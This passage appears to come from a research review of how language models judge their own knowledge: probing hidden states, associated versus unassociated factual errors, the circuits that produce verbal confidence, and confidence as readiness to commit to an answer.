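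If $J$ depended only on the wording of the question, it should have stayed the same while the answers improved. The error rates that Fu and colleagues report imply that it fell in Qwen2.5-7B even though the model's accuracy rose. The model judged about 66 percent of questions answerable before the training and 51 percent after it. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share rose from about 82 to 87 percent. The training therefore changed the judgment itself, in different directions in different models, so it is a poor match for the human experiment.

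The models had also not studied these test questions, so the gains on them may reflect better recall or a better answer format more than new facts. In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues tested both studied and new questions. Similar training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the questions it studied from 68 to 87 percent, but the AUROC of $J$ on those questions fell from 0.702 to 0.458, slightly worse than chance. On new questions, accuracy fell from 67 to 55 percent. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a similar loss of about 15 percentage points on facts a model already knew. The loss occurred only when the training included facts new to the model.

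Directly editing the weights had a smaller effect. Fu and colleagues changed 200 facts in one batch, which raised accuracy on those facts from 3.5 to 64 percent and lowered the AUROC from 0.594 to 0.553.

Training on new facts may damage the information a model uses to judge what it knows, or only how it expresses that judgment. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, argue that it damages the expression. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions, it became much less likely to say that a question had no answer. But probes fitted to the original model's hidden states could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions in the trained model, and 60 steps of further training restored much of the lost behavior. However, the probe test used questions with false premises, which a probe might recognize from their wording rather than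 from a record of what the model has learned.

Fu and colleagues' results are also compatible with the signal surviving. They taught the seven models the new facts, then trained them to judge their answers, and every model's AUROC ended above its original level. But this training supplied new graded answers, so it could have taught the models a new way to judge instead of recovering the old one. Such training also doesn't always work, as two Llama 2 models stayed at chance.

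The best evidence that a judgment can go out of date comes from a test by Fu and colleagues with three rounds of new facts. They trained the added judgment weights after the first round and then left them unchanged. By the third round, the AUROC had fallen from 0.798 to 0.754, and the model judged 75 percent of the questions it got wrong to be answerable, up from 46 percent. When they retrained the weights after every round, the AUROC stayed near 0.80 and that share fell to 20 percent.

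### Where in the network the judgment forms

Fu and colleagues used *causal tracing* to locate the judgment in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They corrupted the model's representation of the question's subject, then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time and measured how much this brought back the original yes-or-no judgment. Restoring layers about two thirds of the way through the network had the strongest effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, tested on 40 questions, the effect peaked at layer 20 or 21 of 28 for all six prompt wordings.

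Earlier work with the same technique had located factual recall about a third of the way through a network. Training on facts also changed Qwen2.5-7B's early and middle layers most, while training on the judgment mainly changed the late layers. Fu and colleagues infer that the judgment is an assessment of what the model knows rather than part of recalling the fact.

The late peak is weak evidence for that. It appears mainly at the tokens after the question, just before the model writes "yes" or "no", and any yes-or-no reply depends on information reaching those tokens. A question about the same subject that doesn't involve knowledge, such as whether the subject is a person, would be a useful comparison. In Qwen2.5-14B, the late pattern appeared whether the model's answer was right or wrong, and whether it judged "yes" or "no".

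## Whether hidden states register truth or only recall

If a model's stated confidence follows cues such as familiarity, probing its hidden states instead may not solve the problem, because the probe could also depend on a cue. Models mostly answer correctly when they have learned something about the subject of a question and can retrieve it. A probe trained on right and wrong answers could therefore do well just by detecting retrieval, whether or not what the model retrieved is true.

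### Wrong answers drawn from real associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mostly register recall. In their example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, so a model may say he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. The same association would give a correct answer about where he taught law. A model that has learned nothing about a person has no such association, so its guess comes mostly from the wording of the question.

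They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts asking for a real person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and sorted the wrong answers by how much the model had relied on the person's name. For each prompt, they blocked attention from the name, so that the model could no longer draw on it when choosing the answer. They then compared the next-token probabilities with the name available ($P$) and with it blocked ($Q$), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

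$$\text{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum P\log\frac{P}{M}+\tfrac12\sum Q\log\frac{Q}{M},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The divergence is zero if blocking the name changes nothing, for example when a model would give the same father's name for almost anyone. It is large if the answer depends heavily on who the person is. Wrong answers with a divergence above the average for correct answers are *associated* errors, and the rest are *unassociated* errors. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

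Cheang and colleagues then tested how well different measures separate correct answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B:

| Basis of the prediction | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
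| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A person's page views contain no information about the model, yet they detect unassociated errors almost as well as hidden states do. Much of a probe's success with these errors may therefore come from how obscure the person is. For associated errors, page views and the answer's probability are no better than chance, while hidden states still have a weak signal. Part of that signal could come from the type of question, if the model is more often right about birth dates than about spouses, for example.

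When the signal is weak, a detector misses more errors and wrongly flags more correct answers. At one cutoff, a detector caught 87 percent of the unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8 percent of the correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60 percent and wrongly flagged 32 percent at the same cutoff.

Training the model to refuse had the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. It then refused 82 percent of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but 28 percent of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5 percent of questions it had previously answered correctly, so it treated associated errors much like correct answers. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused 33 percent of new questions of that kind.

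Associated errors are more common for well-known people. Among the least popular people, 94 percent of answers were unassociated errors, 5 percent were correct and 1 percent were associated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 34, 52 and 14 percent. Most errors about the most popular people were still detectable, but the share of errors that were hard to detect rose from about 1 percent to 29 percent. Cheang and colleagues point out that this matters in practice if users mostly ask about popular subjects.

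### Sorting errors by an internal measure

This design is somewhat circular, because Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by an internal measure and then showed that the two groups differ internally. The threshold makes this worse by defining associated errors as wrong answers that depend on the name more than the average correct answer does. A probe could do poorly on them because of that selection alone.

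Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their attention results follow from the sorting, but reply that two other interventions gave results consistent with it. Corrupting the hidden states at either the person's name or the last token changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated errors. However, corrupting the name's hidden states removes much the same information as blocking attention from the name, so the two should give similar results whatever hidden states register. The page views are better evidence because they come from outside the model and weren't used in the sorting.

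In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by creating the associations themselves. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on biographies of some of them. They set the probability $\rho$ that a person's surname determined an attribute, which was otherwise random. At $\rho = 0.9$, a guess based on the surname is right at least nine times in ten, and the errors concern people whose attribute doesn't match the one associated with their surname.

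As $\rho$ rose, detection worsened sharply, both for linear probes on hidden states and for measures based on the models' output. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and models with a billion parameters did no better than much smaller ones. Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified type of model, that generalizing well requires relying on such correlations. A model that only memorized its examples would make errors that are easy to detect, but it would not generalize to new ones.

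GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two open models with 20 and 30 billion parameters were tested for the same pattern using short factual questions. The models rated their own confidence higher and answered more consistently when the entities in the question and their answer appeared together more often in Wikipedia articles. In the two open models, the detectors, including probes, did barely better than chance in the group where these entities appeared together most often.

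These results extend Ni and colleagues' finding from token probabilities to stated confidence. But Wang and colleagues describe the confidence ratings as averages over the models' responses, so correct answers may account for part of the rise. Co-occurrence in real text is also only a rough substitute for $\rho$, because it usually accompanies correct answers.

Not all confident errors are this hard to detect. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model consistently answered correctly and changed the prompt in ways that led it to answer some of them wrongly. Between 9 and 43 percent of these errors came with high certainty. A probe trained on such cases handled them better than general-purpose methods, though only by 1 to 5 percent. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that a probe improved the detection of unreliable answers in their experiments with false passages.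 In Simhi and colleagues' cases, the model's hidden states could contain traces of the right answer because the model had learned it, unlike a model that has learned only that Obama is connected with Chicago.

### From written statements to a model's own answers

Much of the early evidence for a truth signal came from statements researchers constructed, many of them implausible. In Azaria and Mitchell's set, one false statement gave hydrogen an atomic number of 34. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated their experiment and got nearly the same results. They then replaced the false statements with more plausible ones that the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. The best average accuracy for Llama 2 7B fell from 83 to 77 percent, so most of the signal survived.

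The probes' advantage over guessing mostly disappeared when the researchers used answers the models had written themselves. The researchers asked Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B each trivia question ten times, had GPT-4o mini grade the answers, and kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. Probes trained on these answers classified 56 to 59 percent of new answers correctly, where guessing would give about 50 percent.

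Keeping only half-known questions prevents a probe from succeeding by recognizing hard ones. The result therefore suggests that much of probes' success on ordinary question sets comes from recognizing which questions are hard. It doesn't show that hidden states contain no information about truth, because the model is least settled on half-known questions and any signal there is likely to be weak.

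*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a somewhat better result for logic puzzles. When a 2.6-billion-parameter model had given both a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning scored the right one higher 74 percent of the time. But a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the information was already visible in the text. On a second set of puzzles, the signal was strongest when the wrong answer came sooner than the right one, which suggests the probe partly detects how quickly the model settles on an answer.

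*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes also generally fail to transfer to tasks they were not trained on, with exceptions for some pairs of tasks. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests truth probes on statements reworded to look less like the text models learn from, but with the same meaning. It concludes that the probes depend on superficial resemblance to that text, which would mean that the truth signal partly reflects familiarity.

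*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) presents opposing evidence from Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statements worked well on the other four. They failed on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and a probe trained on one unusual form of lying usually ranked false statements above true ones across the five types, with an AUROC of about 0.28. But a probe trained on all the types together did well on each, so a general direction exists even though training on a single task does not find it.

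That direction may still be of little help with honest mistakes. A model that says something false to please a user may well have learned the right answer, and its hidden states can differ from those behind a sincere reply. In an associated error, what the model has learned supports the false answer.

### One model's hidden states against another's

Even when a probe predicts a model's errors, the information it uses may be about the question, in which case any capable reader could make the same prediction. Nelson and colleagues addressed the same problem in humans by comparing a person's feeling of knowing with other people's.

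Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a text encoder to predict from the question alone whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The encoder has only 22.7 million parameters, far too few to store many of the answers, but it reached an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83, depending on the question set. Probes on Llama's hidden states scored roughly 0.06 to 0.15 higher.

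Seo and colleagues then removed some of the clues that the encoder relied on, such as the yes-or-no format, which makes a question easier to get right by guessing. Without these clues, the encoder's AUROC on one set fell from 0.68 to 0.55 and the probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.73, so the probe's lead grew. But a large model also captures the meaning of questions better than a tiny encoder does, so the lead may not reflect anything about Llama's own knowledge.

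*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports the most favorable result for hidden states. They had only a small advantage over features of the question for Qwen3-1.7B, but for Llama 3.2 3B, a probe of its hidden states beat the best text-based predictor by 21 to 25 percentage points on two trivia sets. On a different question set, the probe kept about 81 percent of its margin over always predicting the more common outcome. Llama 3's refusal training may have strengthened the signal. The text-based predictors were also simple, mostly using word counts and features such as length and topic. A predictor using another model's hidden states would have been a harder test.

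Ashuach and colleagues did use that harder test. They found a 5 percent advantage on factual questions where two models disagreed, but this is 5 percent of the remaining distance to a perfect score, and the AUROC rose by only about 0.02 to 0.03. Their reported differences imply that the three main models' own hidden states had an average AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. A model's hidden states may contain some privileged information about such a question and still be poor predictors of whether its answer is correct.

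Even this small advantage may be inflated. Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all questions, and the two models succeed or fail together on most of them. A probe on the other model's hidden states could therefore learn to rely on signs that the other model will succeed, which would give wrong predictions where the models disagree. But this could only happen if hidden states contain signs specific to the model they come from, so the existence of some privileged information is easier to defend than its size.

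The advantage was absent in the early layers and appeared about 25 to 40 percent of the way through the network, which fits a signal that arises as the model retrieves facts. The advantage was also absent in mathematics, perhaps because difficulty there depends more on the problem than on what a particular model has learned. Ashuach and colleagues also reduced the questions to their names and nouns. Familiarity with those concepts accounted for a substantial part of what the probes could predict on factual questions.

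In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found that larger models predict their own correctness no better than other models do, although the researchers trained whole models instead of using probes. Llama 3 70B, trained to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, was right 77.6 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's correctness about as well, at 78.2 percent. But Llama answers about 78 percent of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about the same. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that the two models are equally good at predicting Llama's errors.

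Xiao and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from a predictor that could also read the answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models. For answers by Llama 3.1 8B, it had an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 when they trained it on Llama's answers alone, so learning from other models' mistakes helped it predict Llama's. The predictor did less well on new question sets, and they did not compare it with a probe on Llama's hidden states in this test. Still, much of what predicts an error is evidently available to an outside reader.

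How much hidden states add also depends on how well errors can be predicted without them. In Li and colleagues' task of recalling cybersecurity identifiers, the identifier that Qwen2.5-7B wrote was enough to predict errors with an AUROC of 0.98. That left almost no room for improvement, so the tiny gain from hidden states on that task is weak evidence about what they contain.

### Errors that probes share with stated confidence

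A probe is most trustworthy when a model answers a question about something it has barely learned. For example, when Brzezinka's Polish models described invented athletes, their hidden states contained a useful signal that the answers were unreliable, but the answers didn't mention it. A model that included this signal in its answers would be more honest and more accurate.

When a strong association leads a model to the wrong answer, its internal signals are much less useful for detecting the error. The answer's probability is no lower than for correct answers, and the hidden states look much the same. Answer consistency also helps little, with an AUROC of about 0.62 for these errors in Cheang and colleagues' tests. They did not test stated confidence, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it too is high for these errors. A model's stated confidence could then match its internal signal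 perfectly and still be too high. Catching such errors requires evidence from outside the model, and Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against retrieved documents or with separate fact-checking tools.

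## How a model produces the confidence number it states

Models often state high confidence in the same errors that probes miss. To find out why, researchers change a hidden state at one token and layer and check whether the stated confidence changes. Two studies that did this in detail reached different conclusions. One describes a graded assessment that the model makes before it is asked for one, while the other describes a few components late in the model that raise the stated confidence whether or not the answer is true.

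### Stored in advance or computed on request

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, compares two hypotheses. The *just-in-time* hypothesis is that the model computes its confidence only when it has to write it, by going back to the question and answer. The *cached-retrieval* hypothesis is that the model assesses the answer earlier, stores the result in a hidden state, and retrieves it when it has to write its confidence.

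The researchers could distinguish the two because a hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. They gave Gemma 3 27B a prompt containing a trivia question, its earlier answer, a line break, instructions to choose one of ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon. The line break comes before the request for a rating, so the hidden state there cannot depend on that request. The model has to give its rating at the final colon.

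They began with steering, using a direction made in the same way as Miao and Ungar's, from the 25 correct answers with the highest ratings and the 25 with the lowest. Because all 50 answers were correct, the direction can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. The vectors they added were 6 or 15 percent as long as a typical hidden state, compared with 75 percent in Miao and Ungar's strongest steering.

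Adding the direction at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Adding it at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and adding it at the token right after the line break had no effect. The effect at the line break suggests that the model does not compute confidence only on request, because steering there should then have done nothing.

Steering can push a model into states it doesn't normally enter, so the researchers also tested whether the line break carries confidence by itself. They replaced the input for every answer token with an average taken from other questions, so the model could not read the answer it was rating. On 200 answers it had been confident about, its rating fell to the lowest category. They then restored one original hidden state at a time, as Fu and colleagues did in their causal tracing. Restoring the line break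 at layer 25 recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence, and restoring the next token recovered none. The line break therefore holds enough information to raise the rating without the answer, but it is not the only place that matters, because most of the lost confidence did not return.

To test whether the line break holds an assessment of the answer or only a copy of it, the researchers moved its hidden state from one question to another of similar length. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. Both shifts were larger than the disruption from swapping states between questions with the same level of confidence, and the effect was strongest at layer 26. A copy of one answer would not shift the rating of a different answer in a consistent direction, but a general cue, such as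 how familiar the question was, would.

In the last set of experiments, the researchers used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. They blocked one token from attending to another across 12 layers at a time and counted how many of 500 ratings changed.

| Connection they blocked | Ratings that changed, at the peak |
|---|---|
| From the final colon to the token after the line break (a control) | About 10% |
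| From the final colon to the question and answer | About 10% |
| From the final colon to the line break | About 21%, in layers 30 to 36 |
| From the line break to the answer | About 20%, in layers 22 to 28 |

Cutting the final colon off from the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so the model does not seem to reassess the answer at that point. The other two rows suggest that information from the answer moves to the line break in the middle layers, then to the final colon about eight layers later.

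The route is less clear with the longer prompt. Stopping the final colon from attending to the line break had no effect, probably because the information can also pass through the more than one hundred instruction tokens between them. When the researchers stopped every later token from attending to the answer, 70 percent of the ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to it, 40 percent still changed. So a good deal of the information in the instruction tokens seems to come directly from the answer, and some of the assessment may happen after the request. The researchers call cached retrieval the dominant route rather than the only one.

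The prompt also begins by introducing a question and the model's earlier answer, which may be enough to start an evaluation. The experiments show that the model assesses an answer before reading a request to rate it, but they don't establish that it does so in an ordinary conversation.

The main results held for Qwen2.5-7B and for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They mostly held for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in text before answering. In Magistral, replacing the line break's hidden state with an average had no effect on the rating. Information about confidence was spread over the reasoning text and was strongest at its last token, so the model could get it from there instead of from the line break.

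### How much token probability leaves unexplained

To test whether stated confidence is just token-probability confidence put into words, the researchers summarized the probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the first. Together, these summaries explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38 percent. Steering at the last token before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word, had no effect on the rating.

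Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. In their later paper on error detection, they compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. Someone who recalls the wrong name may still recognize, on hearing it, that it is wrong. A model that used only the signal behind its choice could never recognize its own error, because that signal is always highest for the answer it chose.

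The "richer" information in the other 38 percent did not make Gemma's stated confidence a better guide to correctness than token probabilities alone. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability. The other 38 percent could reflect how familiar the question is or how much related information the model retrieves, since token probabilities mostly lack that information too. The finding is therefore as compatible with the cue explanation as with a real check on the answer.

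The size of the figure is uncertain too. It comes from layer 40, well above the layers where the line break had its strongest effect on the rating, so the model may not use all of it. The six summaries cover only the tokens the model wrote, not the alternatives. The ratings were also only moderately stable. Two ratings of the same answer, one with the instructions before the question and one with them after the answer, correlated at 0.63.

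### The components that write a high number

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers that models gave with high confidence. They asked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B factual questions, then asked for a confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have given the right one, and asked for the confidence again. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect", and they replaced this with "politician".

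They needed a measure that moves smoothly, so they used the model's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. They took the average logit for six high numbers, from 70 to 99, and subtracted the average for six low ones, from 0 to 30:

$$L = \overline{\text{logit}}_{\text{high}} - \overline{\text{logit}}_{\text{low}}$$

A fall in $L$ means the model has shifted toward low numbers. Changes in $L$ correlated with changes in the number the model wrote (0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama).

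Putting in the truth sometimes lowered $L$ sharply, sometimes raised it, and sometimes barely changed it. Zhao and colleagues kept only the cases with a sharp fall, reasoning that these show inflated confidence collapsing. For every connection between the model's components, they then multiplied the difference in its signal between the original and edited conversations by the sensitivity of $L$ to that signal.

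The connections that mattered most formed a small network. In Qwen, this network consisted almost entirely of feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) in layers 24 to 35 of 36. Eight of the ten most important components for one set of questions were also in the top ten for the other two. When the researchers disabled Llama's components one by one, the ones that mattered were four feed-forward blocks and two attention heads, from layer 13 upward. Removing the 3,000 strongest connections, less than 0.6 percent of the total, eliminated 74 to 79 percent of $L$. Weakening the signal from the top ten components improved calibration.

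Some of the results are less surprising because these components are close to the output. When the researchers replaced the activity of Qwen's top ten components with their activity from the edited conversation, $L$ fell by about as much as when they edited the answer itself. But the last few layers have to carry whatever the model is about to write, so replacing their activity at the final token will change the number even if earlier layers determined it.

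Zhao and colleagues also compared this network with the one that produces the factual answer, and found that the two shared only about three of their top ten components. They take this as a sign that stated confidence does not match the model's factual knowledge. But "90" and "politician" are different tokens, so the components near the output would probably differ even if both answers drew on the same knowledge.

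### What a plausible wrong answer does

The main comparison confounds two changes. Replacing "architect" with "politician" makes the answer true, but it also replaces an answer the model chose with one it didn't. Either change could have caused the fall in confidence. If the first did, the network would be responding to truth, but in the wrong direction, by lowering its confidence when the answer is true.

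To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-3B with other replacements. The examples are for Henry Feilden's occupation.

| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Example | Average change in $L$ | Top-ten components in common with the main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| The right answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
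| A plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | −8.68 | 7 |

The row for the plausible wrong answer is the control needed to test whether an answer's truth has any effect. The right answer and the plausible wrong answer are both replacements, but only one is true, so any difference between their results would be an effect of truth. The difference is small, and it favors the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the network responds to the answer the model has committed to, and hardly at all to whether that answer is correct.

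Even "board game" as an occupation lowered $L$ only slightly more than "priest" did. If the model were judging how well each answer fits the question, "board game" should have lowered $L$ much more. However, $L$ averaged only about 10 before any replacement, so there may not have been much room for it to fall further.

However, the claim holds only for a selected set of cases. The model had answered all of these questions wrongly, and often it may never have learned the right answer. In those cases, even a good judge with the same knowledge would have no reason to prefer "politician" to "priest". A fairer test would use questions the model usually answers correctly and compare the right answer with a plausible wrong one. Zhao and colleagues also left out the cases where the correct answer raised confidence. When they searched for the components behind those cases, none of the top ten matched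 the ten from the main experiment, so another part of the same model may respond to correct answers. But they report no control with plausible wrong answers for that part, so it could be responding to something else.

Two other studies fit the idea that models are more confident in answers they would have given themselves. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B generate up to 30 answers to each question and measured the model's confidence in each one. For most pairs of answers to the same question, the confidence hardly differed. All of these answers came from the model's own samples, and some may have differed only in wording. Zhao and colleagues found that any replacement lowered confidence a great deal, but they brought in answers from outside and selected cases where doing so made a difference.

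The other study, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), presented the same multiple-choice answers either as the model's own or as a user's. Confidence was generally higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. For one group of wrong answers, it was close to zero when they were attributed to the user and as high as 60 percent when they were attributed to the model. This effect can't explain why confidence fell in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, because they presented every replacement as the model's own answer. It could explain part of the model's high initial confidence, if the model treats an answer it would not have chosen as less its own.

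### Tracing the number to training text

A habit of writing high numbers would have to come from training. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for its source in the public training data of the OLMo models. For each question, they used a keyword search to find training texts similar to the question and answer, and texts similar to the request for a confidence number and the model's reply. The second kind might be any passage that contains the word "confidence".

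They then estimated how much each text had influenced the stated confidence. The estimate compares two gradients, which describe how the model would change if it trained on the text and how it would change if it trained on the exchange about confidence. The more similar the two, the higher the influence. Finally, they paired each text about the content with each text about confidence and computed a ratio:

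$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the content text has more influence}}{\text{pairs in which the confidence text has more influence}}$$

The ratio was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B, so general talk of confidence outweighed relevant content only in the largest model. Xia and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified, and that larger models may be more sensitive to such surface patterns.

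The differences are smaller than the ratios make them look. A ratio of 0.78 means the content text won about 44 percent of the pairs, and 1.42 means it won about 59 percent. For OLMo2-13B, the content texts had a higher average influence than the confidence texts, so even the direction of the difference depends on how one adds up the scores.

A more serious problem is that the ratios hardly changed, to 0.75, 1.41 and 1.17, when Xia and colleagues left out the stated confidence itself. This suggests that the method may mostly measure what influences the rest of the exchange (the question, the answer and the wording of the request), although Xia and colleagues present it as a sign that the method is robust. They also did not retrain a model without the influential texts to see whether its confidence changed. The study makes it plausible that a learned style of speech is one source of the stated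 confidence, but adds little evidence that it is the main one.

### A graded assessment and an inflated habit

The DeepMind experiments and those of Zhao and colleagues examine different stages of the process, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do. The DeepMind experiments examine the line break, where a model gathers its assessment of the answer, while the components that Zhao and colleagues found act at the last token, where the model writes the number. A model could assess its answers with some accuracy and then add a bias toward high numbers at the end. Its stated confidence would then be too high overall but would still rank answers partly in the right order, as Gemma's does.

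Model size probably explains part of the difference. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller relative of the DeepMind researchers' main model, on similar trivia questions. The model gave ratings at the top of the scale 97.7 percent of the time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. Probes on its hidden states reached AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84 on the same questions, so the hidden states contained information about the model's errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

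Cacioli asked for an answer and a percentage in a single reply, while the DeepMind researchers showed Gemma its answer and asked for a category. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the 27-billion-parameter model did about equally well with categories, a 0–100 scale and a single digit (AUROCs of 0.71, 0.73 and 0.68).

But size can't be the only cause, because Qwen2.5-7B got very different results in the two groups' studies. Its expected calibration error was 0.06 in the DeepMind study, which used ten categories and trivia questions, but 0.647 and 0.626 in Zhao and colleagues' study, which used a 0–99 scale and two other sets of questions. Harder questions would raise the error even if the model used the scale in the same way, because a habitual answer of 90 is further from the model's accuracy when most of its answers are wrong. Neither study varied the prompt and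 the questions separately for this model, so we don't know how much each contributed.

There is more direct evidence that the answer format affects how much confidence small models express. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one where a pencil is in one of three boxes and the clues rule out either one box or two. When the clues left the answer open, the model expressed certainty in 14 percent of cases when it had to finish a sentence in words, in 27 percent when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80 percent when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

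They also looked for features that drive these replies and found a small group that pushed the model toward words like "might". When they suppressed the top 20, the model stopped expressing uncertainty altogether. Suppressing the 20 features most specific to certainty changed nothing. Mazzaccara and colleagues infer that the model expresses certainty by default, unless the uncertainty features are active enough to override it.

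Strengthening the same 20 features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences and turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know", but it corrected only one of 241 overconfident scores. In this model, whatever produces hedged language barely affects the number. The prompt may partly explain this, because it asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes-or-no question. A model could reasonably give a 5 if it was certain that the clues were not enough to determine the answer.

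Applying Zhao and colleagues' replacements to Gemma 3 27B while recording the hidden state at the line break would show where the number goes wrong. If that state differed between a right answer and a plausible wrong one but the rating did not, the model would be losing a useful signal between the hidden state and the output. If the state was the same for both, the model's assessment would be based on something other than whether the answer is correct.

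## Stated confidence as a sign of willingness to stand by an answer

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer. On this account, Qwen3-14B's 85 percent for York would indicate that the model is willing to give a user that answer, and only loosely that the answer is right.

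### Rating an answer, then deciding whether to give it

Kumaran adapted an experiment in which a rodent judges which of two odors dominates a mixture, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial. In the adapted version, a language model answers a multiple-choice question with a single digit. In a separate request, it sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be correct, using either one of ten labels or a whole number from 0 to 100. Neither request mentions abstaining.

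In the second phase, the model receives the question and its earlier answer again and decides whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The standard prompt includes an instruction to be cautious and a false warning that some questions have no correct option.

Kumaran first tested four models that answered without reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. Each answered four-option factual questions from SimpleQA and ten-option science questions from MMLU-Pro. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, the models abstained on 6 to 83 percent of questions. They always abstained more often when their answers were wrong than when they were right, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points.

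For each measure of confidence, Kumaran computed how much better it predicts abstention than correctness:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

| Measure | Gap across the eight combinations |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten labels | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Token-probability confidence | −0.06 to +0.14 |

The gap was largest for Gemma 4 on the factual questions. Its labelled ratings predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.80 but correctness with only 0.53, barely better than chance. Its token probabilities predicted both about equally well, at roughly 0.65.

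The contrast is less clear for GPT-4o. Its gap on the same questions was 0.12 for the labels and 0.10 for token probability. Removing the warning from the prompt cut GPT-4o's abstentions on these questions from 72 to 35 percent, but the gap for labelled ratings stayed positive in all eight combinations.

Part of the gap may come from the prompts. The model gives its rating and decides whether to abstain after a prompt shows it a finished answer and asks it to judge that answer, while the token probability is measured as the model chooses the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and found that how stated confidence compared with token-probability confidence depended on how they measured each one.

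### An honest estimate can produce the same gap

Suppose a model estimates its accuracy and abstains whenever the estimate is below 50 percent. It rates 50 answers at 80 percent, of which 40 are right, and another 50 at 40 percent, of which 20 are right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. The ratings predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.71. The gap of 0.29 is larger than any in the table, even though the ratings are only estimates of correctness.

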